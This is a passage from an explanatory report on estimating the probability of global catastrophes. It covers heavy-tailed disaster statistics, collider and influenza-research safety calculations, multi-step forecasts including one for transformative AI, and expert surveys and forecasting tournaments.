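| Cirillo and Taleb | Epidemics since 429 BC | 0.62 | 70 times |
| Marani and colleagues | Epidemics, 1600–1945, by intensity | 0.71 | 135 times |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Chemical and biological attacks | 0.5 | 32 times |
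| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Wars, 1820–1997 | 0.41 | 17 times |

Every slope is below 1, so the studies agree that the few largest events account for most of the deaths, but they agree much less about how rare those events are. The slopes of 0.41 and 0.53 come from wars of nearly the same period, yet if both lines start at 1,000 deaths, the estimated chances of a war killing at least five billion people differ more than sixfold.

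### The dismal theorem

Heavy tails can also make standard cost-benefit analysis unworkable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) argued that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no limit, a result known as the dismal theorem.

Economists generally assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Let c be future consumption as a fraction of today's. A common formula values an extra unit at c^(−η), where η measures how quickly need rises with poverty. If η is 2, people reduced to a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now. To decide how much to give up today for a guaranteed extra unit in the future, an economist averages this value over all possible futures. The theorem is that the average can be infinite:

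E[c^(−η)] = ∞

The cause is uncertainty about the odds themselves, because analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate makes the tail heavier, and the chance of near-total ruin then shrinks too slowly to offset the rapidly rising value of consumption to people who have almost nothing. More data reduce the problem but never remove it. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should sacrifice nearly everything they have today for a tiny guaranteed benefit in that future.

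The economist William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special conditions, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, even extinction, the infinity disappears. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" of his approach than to the particular form he had given them (Weitzman 2011).

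Nordhaus's objection rules out an infinite answer, but a finite answer may still depend almost entirely on where the economist sets the limit. Suppose η is 2 and the chance that consumption falls below a given fraction of today's level is proportional to that fraction. If consumption cannot fall below 1 per cent of today's level, the worst cases make a finite contribution. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent makes their contribution about ten times larger, and records of past disasters contain no information about which limit is right.

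### Dragon-kings

Under a power law, the largest events are ordinary ones that happened to grow. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* concludes from Richardson's pattern that there is no basic statistical difference between small wars and catastrophic ones, because the same curve gives the odds of both. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that in many systems the very largest events, which he calls dragon-kings, are different in kind. According to *Prediction* (2010), "dragon" suggests an animal outside the normal kingdom, and "king" refers to monarchs whose fortunes are too large for the curve that fits their subjects' wealth.

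Sornette believes that dragon-kings have causes of their own, often a tipping point at which many parts of a system begin to reinforce one another. In a stock market, for example, rising prices attract borrowers and imitators, who push prices higher until the whole market is fragile. A crash is the last stage of this process, which analysts might detect in advance. *Prediction* contrasts this with the "black swan" view, in which a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop growing, and so gives no warning. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group correctly warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These successes are weak evidence unless we also know how many of the group's warnings proved false.

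If some disasters are dragon-kings, extending the line from small events understates how often the largest occur, but the largest may be easier to prevent because of warning signs. Sornette's six examples are city sizes, cracking materials, turbulent fluids, financial losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes, and do not include wars, epidemics or attacks. Clauset found no sign that the World Wars stood apart from his line. A future war could still be a dragon-king. For example, a nuclear war that began with a false warning of incoming missiles would have a cause that no war in his data shares.

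### One unchanged process

Extreme value methods extrapolate from a single process and assume that it stays the same, so they cannot account for a new cause of harm, such as the dam upstream of the town.

The disaster studies also have this limit. Marani and colleagues fitted their curve only to epidemics before 1945, because modern vaccines and treatments had changed the course of disease. The same reasoning applies to a technology that makes disease worse. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia, whereas people now have the means to kill the whole population of the world. Most of the conflicts in their data happened before anyone had those means. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that could give many more people access to advanced biological weapons. Researchers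 who apply extreme value methods to AI models can at least collect new data from each new model, but nobody can do that with wars or pandemics.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, warns against setting the general statistics aside without "some real reason" to think that a case is different. The warning is a sensible guard against special pleading, and a demonstrated change in the cause of harm is such a reason. Suppose natural pandemics kill most of humanity once in 12,000 years, and engineered ones add a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The total risk is then about 1 in 920 a year, of which natural disease accounts for 8 per cent. Four centuries of epidemic records help estimate only that 8 per cent. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and a real estimate would have to come from evidence about laboratories, weapons and the people who might use them.

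## Safety calculations and chains of estimated steps

Before the first test of a technology there are no past cases to count, so scientists have sometimes had to calculate whether the test would be safe. In 1942, before any atomic bomb had been built, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat from one could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the air would lose more heat as radiation than fusion would add. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945, and Teller and two colleagues wrote up a full calculation the next year. They were confident of the result but recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

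The calculation for the Castle Bravo test, by contrast, was wrong because the designers left lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, out of their account of the reaction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the mistake as neglecting the "decay" of lithium-7, a loose term, since lithium-7 is stable. Fast neutrons from the explosion split it, and one of the products was tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. The physicists at Los Alamos made this mistake even though they were among the best in the world and knew how much was at stake.

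### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that a reader should not simply adopt that number, because it holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. The estimate cannot reflect an argument flaw, which is an error in the theory, model or calculation behind it.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the chance of the catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

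P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that the report supplies. The reader has to estimate the others. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again one in a thousand. The sum is

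P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second part. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a large biomedical database, which found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions followed honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. However, physics may be more reliable than medicine, and a safety report on a feared experiment gets far more attention than the average paper.

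The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
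| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

This number is roughly the probability a sensible person would have given the catastrophe without the report. If the report turns out to be wrong, someone who already thought the catastrophe almost impossible still has little reason to worry, but someone who had real grounds for worry still has them. The formula therefore limits how much reassurance a single argument can give, but it does not determine how worried someone should be before considering that argument.

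For most risk estimates, doubt about the underlying argument could just as well lower the figure as raise it. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. By the same logic, doubt should lower an estimate that disaster is almost certain. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, because an added chance of 0.001 per cent raises 10 per cent to only 10.001 per cent.

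A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, so that no mistake is common to both. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even a reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong, and that the report's figure should stand, ends up with a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

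### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might take Newton's law of gravity as the theory. The model applies it to this case, with the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies and a decision about whether to include the pull of the other planets. The calculation then works out the path. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculation is correct, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

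P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

With 99.9 per cent confidence in each of the three parts, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 0.3 per cent. "Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is slightly wrong, but the error is too small to matter for most asteroids.

Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, since the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was a failure of theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but no physicist then knew that radioactive decay was heating the rock, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

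Calculation errors are often trivial but can still do great damage. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues conclude that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, who have more time to check. Computers also introduce errors. A standard search routine in the programming language Java contained a mistake for nine years before anyone noticed, because it appeared only in very large lists, outside the range people had tried. Measurements at low scale can likewise fail to reveal a small term in a damage formula.

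### Strangelets

Particle accelerators make beams of particles collide at almost the speed of light. Some people have feared that a collision could destroy the Earth, and physicists have answered with a series of safety calculations. One fear concerns strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary matter, had a negative charge and reacted readily with atomic nuclei, one of them could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter.

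The main reassurance is that cosmic rays, natural particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Many had more energy than any accelerator can supply. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon flies off at great speed and has little time to react, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest.

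In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues closed this gap for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in empty space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow down any strangelets from those collisions, and some would end up inside newly forming stars. Dangerous strangelets would make those stars explode, so the number of stellar explosions astronomers see limits how many such strangelets there can be. From this limit, the team calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of the collider's operation.

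Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or 0.3 per cent, which is 1.5 million times the calculated risk. Most errors would leave the collider safe, so the true risk is not 0.3 per cent. But if even one flawed argument in 1.5 million concealed a disaster, the flaws would add a risk as large as the calculated one.

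In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the earlier safety argument was flawed because it had not allowed for the observer selection effect. They used the rate at which planets form to make their own estimate, which put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues call the omission a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, it was not a flaw, and the example is weaker than Ord and colleagues suggest. Either way, the new limit was two thousand times lower than the old one, so the suspected error had not hidden a danger.

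### Black holes

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the safety argument about black holes changed several times. In 1999 physicists announced that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two groups of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, could make one. In a 2003 report, CERN replied that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through a process called Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this process, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether it happens.

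Giddings and Mangano then published a much stronger argument in 2008. It has three layers, each intended to hold if the ones before it fail:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay rapidly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped some of them long ago, with no ill effect.
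3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or grow so quickly that cosmic-ray black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

The last layer relies on telescope observations and does not need Hawking radiation. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer covers some of the risk that the others leave open. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed the conclusion, and Johnson writes that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all.

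Johnson sees signs of a search for reassurance in this history. All five members of the official safety group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division, and Giddings was about to become a visitor there. A leading CERN theorist later called the outcome of the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson adds that none of this makes the collider dangerous. Honest scientists would also replace an argument when someone finds a flaw in it, so we cannot tell bias from good practice by the changes alone. But confident statements about collider safety have turned out to be wrong, at least once within two years.

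Ord and colleagues did not think the 2008 argument was enough. If society would accept an experiment with at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the end of the world would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of that disaster must be below 1,000/6,500,000,000, or about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for such a low figure without further work.

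Many physicists would disagree, because the disaster requires several speculative ideas to all be true, and each seems unlikely even before anyone reads a safety report. The dispute is about the last term of the formula, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of its value. The collider started up in 2008, and physicists later used it to find the Higgs boson. Both sides expected it to run safely, since it almost certainly would have even if the risk of disaster were one in a million.

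### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of error in a safety argument does not rule out every action. If no argument is certain, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and the stakes would be just as high as with a collider. But they see no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, and the two tiny risks cancel out.

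This works for pencils because we have no reason to think one choice more dangerous than the other. Strangelets are different, since physicists had described in published papers how they might form and spread. The reply doesn't settle the many cases in between, where someone has described a mechanism but few experts take it seriously. It also perhaps gives too much weight to whether a mechanism has been described, since a critic with a vivid imagination can always supply one. The collider might equally lead to knowledge that some day saves the world.

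### Multiplying the steps

When theory cannot supply a single calculation, analysts often break the path to disaster into steps and estimate each one. A chain of events happens only if every step does, so its probability is the product

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying six steps at 50 per cent each gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the result is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, almost seventeen times as high. Few people could say with confidence whether an unfamiliar event has a 50 or an 80 per cent chance. The numbers often come from expert judgement, so a precise-looking product may rest entirely on degrees of belief.

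The method is most convincing where records exist for each step even though the final event has never happened. For example, laboratory workers sometimes infect themselves, and new strains of influenza sometimes spread around the world. Multiplying the two rates should give some idea of how often a laboratory accident will start a pandemic.

### The influenza dispute

Around 2011, two groups of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work and called for a risk assessment. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk in two steps. American high-security laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate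 of 0.2 per cent a year. From influenza models, they took a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated how many people such a pandemic would kill, and made an error of the kind that Ord and colleagues warn about. If 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people catch the disease and 1 to 60 per cent of those die, the toll is between 17 million and 1.6 billion, but the paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion. Their next figure, a minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, fits 17 million much better than 2 million, so they probably made the mistake when writing up the result. A later review of the dispute repeated the wrong number.

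Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, who had led one of the two ferret studies, objected that the calculation ignored his laboratory's precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), he used the same two steps and concluded that an infection there would spread to others far less often than once in 33 billion years. Beard and colleagues cite the two estimates as a warning because they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

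Comparing the two calculations for one laboratory with ten workers shows where the gap comes from.

| Fouchier's change | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which the record had none, and counts by worker | 14 |
| Better equipment, training and supervision | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any known exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated patients give off less virus | 100 |
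| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 |
| All together | about 40 million |

None of the changes is absurd, and Fouchier calls several of them conservative. Their effect comes from multiplying them together. The largest changes are also the least well supported. Fouchier says that the benefit of the better equipment and training is unknown and that he assumes a factor of ten.

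Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every line of Fouchier's calculation. They called the round factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination would make a patient 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection early. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the original record had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2 per cent rate already largely reflected those protections.

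The absence of viral infections in the record also sets only a loose upper limit on their rate. As when humanity's survival is used to limit estimates of extinction risk, n years without an accident rule out only rates above about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15 per cent a year, hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier wanted to replace. The limit for virus laboratories alone would be higher, because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses. Fouchier also points to a decade of influenza transmission studies without a recorded infection, but ruling out a rate of 0.2 per cent a year would take about 1,500 laboratory-years.

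The most damaging objection concerns accidents that happen after material leaves the laboratory. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently disclosed, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. The recipients lacked the sender's special equipment and had no reason to expect vaccination, drugs or quarantine, so one mistaken belief defeated all the safeguards at once. Suppose that such a mistake infects someone once in 100,000 laboratory-years, an invented figure. If the infection then has a 5 per cent chance of spreading widely, the risk is 1 in 2 million a year, more than ten thousand times Fouchier's highest estimate for his laboratory.

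Fouchier's strongest point is that a well-run laboratory should be safer than the average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed this among the reasons their estimate might be too high, along with the possibility that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread poorly in people. They also listed reasons it might be too low, such as laxer standards in other countries. Their estimate is a rough average for a class of laboratories and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a particular one, but it is much harder to believe that it is too high by a factor of ten million.

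Others have tried to narrow the range. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, multiplied a 0.03 per cent chance of an infection in the community by a 10 per cent chance of global spread and got 3 in 100,000. Fouchier (2015) replied that Dutch and American inspectors had approved his laboratory's procedures, and that many of the arguments against his work apply equally to research on natural germs. A longer assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, summarised by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, put the yearly chance that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. The upper figure is fifty times the lower, but both are far above Fouchier's.

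Small yearly risks also add up across laboratories and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 laboratories that were working on such modified bird flu viruses in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4 to 13 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within ten years. At Fouchier's rate, the chance would be below 1 in 200 million.

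Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, doubted that another calculation would settle the dispute. The two sides used different units, some counting by laboratory and others by worker, and they disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier set aside the American accidents because they had caused no infections or involved other germs or less secure laboratories, while his critics thought they showed how safety procedures fail in general. Rozell recommended redesigning the research so that there is less to escape, for example by using weaker viruses, which would reduce the danger whichever estimate is right.

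### Nuclear war and nuclear reactors

Martin Hellman's four-step model of nuclear war has the same structure. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that a dangerous provocation occurs in 5 per cent of years and that one in three becomes a crisis like the one over Cuba. Suppose also that such a crisis has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to all-out war. The yearly risk of all-out war is then between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 240, and the whole of that range comes from uncertainty about the last two steps.

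History gives some guidance on the first two steps, because provocations and crises have happened. It gives almost none on the last two, because no crisis between nuclear powers has yet led to the use of a nuclear weapon. The last two steps account for all of the 25-fold range. Beard and colleagues also report that Hellman openly selected his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". That may be a sensible way to argue for a minimum level of risk, but it does not produce a best estimate. A chain that starts with a political crisis also leaves out wars that start with a false alarm when there is no crisis.

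Engineers use more elaborate versions for nuclear reactors. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. The engineer multiplies the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and adds them when any one is enough. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

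The first full study of this kind for American reactors, directed by Norman Rasmussen, appeared in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

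The accident at Three Mile Island could not by itself disprove Rasmussen's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year, but it made the estimate harder to believe. At that rate, the chance of a melted core within 400 reactor-years is only 2 per cent. The accident nevertheless improved the reputation of his method. Earlier safety work had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, while his study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and both were present at Three Mile Island. The study's event and fault trees had been more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the overall probability of an accident.

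### A ten-step forecast for artificial intelligence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to AI, estimating the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The arrival of such a technology is one step in many accounts of AI catastrophe. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, and got 0.4 per cent. The lowest probability was 16 per cent, for running costs below 25 dollars an hour. Others were 60 per cent for inventing the necessary algorithms, 60 per cent for cheap and capable robots, and 70 per cent for avoiding disruption by war.

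They acknowledge that any method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their result is the same as if each of the ten steps had a probability of about 58 per cent. Ten steps at 79 per cent each would give 10 per cent, and ten at 92 per cent would give about 45 per cent. The judges of the essay contest they entered held estimates between roughly 10 and 45 per cent, so the whole disagreement could come from the judges being somewhat more hopeful at each step.

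Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two errors that could make their figure too low. They might have missed other routes to the same result, or failed to raise their estimates for later steps after assuming success in the earlier ones. They believe they avoided both. The second is very hard to rule out, because AI that learns faster than people would probably help to design chips and robots, and it takes discipline to account for that help at every later step. Their low estimate is also a poor guide to some of the dangers because, as they note, an AI that needed to perform only one destructive task would not have to be cheap and might not need robots.

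### How a chain goes wrong

Splitting an event into more steps tends to lower its estimated probability, even when nothing about the event has changed. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance and divides it into five steps should give the steps an average of 87 per cent, since 0.87⁵ is about a half. If that seems overconfident and they choose 70 per cent for each step, the total falls to 17 per cent. Listing more routes to an event tends to raise the estimate, and analysts can keep adding routes. Ten separate routes to disaster with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance of at least one. It therefore helps to estimate the probability of the whole event directly as well, and to explain any large difference between the two estimates.

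Safety calculations that ignore shared causes of failure make safeguards look more reliable than they are. If a reactor has two cooling pumps that each fail independently once in 100 times, both will fail once in 10,000 times. But if both also depend on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times, they will both stop working about once in 900 times. A third pump on the same supply would hardly help. In 2011 a single tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at Fukushima in Japan.

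Reviews can share a cause of failure too. In 2007 one of the Large Hadron Collider's magnet units broke apart during a test. According to Johnson, the director of the American laboratory that had built it said the designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and so had four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the fault, the chance of all four missing it would have been one in 10,000. It is far more likely that the reviewers made the same assumption. The three layers of the black-hole argument have different physical premises, which is a strength, but the same two people wrote them all.

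An analyst also cannot assign a probability to a step that nobody has identified. The Castle Bravo calculation omitted the lithium-7 reaction, and Fouchier's omitted the misdirected sample. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts can assign probabilities only to the first two groups. The paper proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance specialists, working separately, then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This could shrink the third group, but no one can measure how much of it is left.

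Some of these errors can be detected long before a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues advise checking whether a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, because those predictions can be tested. Fouchier's first step implies less than one infection in a million years at his laboratory, so a single case there would be strong evidence of an error in his calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate implies about one infection every 36 years across 14 such laboratories. Testing that would take decades of honest reporting from all of them, and Lipsitch and Inglesby say laboratories in most countries underreport their infections.

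## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

When researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe step by step, many of the numbers are experts' guesses, so they often ask experts for the probability of the whole catastrophe instead. The answers are credences, or degrees of belief, and their value depends on which experts the researchers choose and how they word the question.

### Polls, Delphi and structured elicitation

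The simplest method is an informal poll. Someone hands out a questionnaire, often at a conference, and reports the median answer. The 2008 Oxford figure of more than ten per cent for a technological catastrophe came from such a poll. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who ran the poll, told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", as Beard and colleagues note.

Polls rely on many people's errors cancelling out. Suppose 101 experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each expert's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more experts will lower that figure further. People at the same conference have usually read the same papers and talked to one another, so their errors are unlikely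 to be independent.

Multiplying medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives and the chance that it then causes extinction. The first answers 90 and 1 per cent, the second 50 and 50 per cent, and the third 10 and 90 per cent. Both medians are 50 per cent, so multiplying them gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, and the median of those is 9 per cent.

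The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, surveys experts in several rounds. They answer separately, and a facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The experts then revise their answers, ideally because they have learned something, though some may move towards the middle just to avoid standing out.

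Other structured expert elicitation methods do not aim for consensus. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts debate directly but give their final estimates anonymously, and the organisers combine them. Roger Cooke's "classical" method first asks the experts questions with known or easily checked answers, and gives more weight to those who do well. This method has outperformed simple averaging in several studies. It is harder to use for extinction, because nobody knows which test questions would reveal skill at estimating something that has never happened.

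An interviewer's questions can greatly change experts' answers. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease whether a natural disease could kill a billion people, many said it could not. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. The specialists had probably not thought the question through before, so a quick poll would have recorded only their first reactions. But pressing people to imagine a disaster may also make it seem more likely to them than it is.

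### A review of 67 claims

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Nearly half of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI did so. The review rates ten methods on four criteria:

- rigour, or how well the method uses the little evidence there is
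- uncertainty, or how well it measures and reports doubt
- accessibility, or how easily a small research group can use it
- utility, or how far the results help people to set policy and persuade them

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
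| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (fault trees that allow for linked causes) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
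| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Beard and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose, but that researchers should use Delphi and similar techniques much more, above all for AI. Adapted scientific models score higher on everything except accessibility, but researchers can use them only where a good model already exists, as it does for the climate and asteroids. Nobody has a comparable model of advanced AI. The ratings are informal judgements by a small team, so small differences between them mean little.

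Seth Baum replied to the review in 2020. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he points out that the better methods in the table tend to be harder to use, which tempts researchers to make quick, poor estimates. His main argument is that estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe also requires estimating severity, because the term covers any event whose harm exceeds some minimum. Beard and colleagues set that minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while others set it at extinction. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century, that one such war in ten would bring civilisation down, and that one in a thousand would kill everyone. The chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is then 3 per cent under the first definition and 0.03 per cent under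 the second. An expert on what starts wars may know nothing about how they affect harvests, so a survey that asks for a single number may require knowledge that no single respondent has.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Beard and colleagues wrote, no superforecasters had estimated the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a contest run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned political events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent.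 A forecast of extinction by 2100 falls outside both the time range and the probability range.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts debated catastrophic risks. It ran from June to October with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, including 32 who specialised in AI. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts.)

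According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Members of the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The reason for rewarding these predictions is that, if careful thought brings people closer to the truth, the best way to guess what other careful people will say is to look for the truth oneself.

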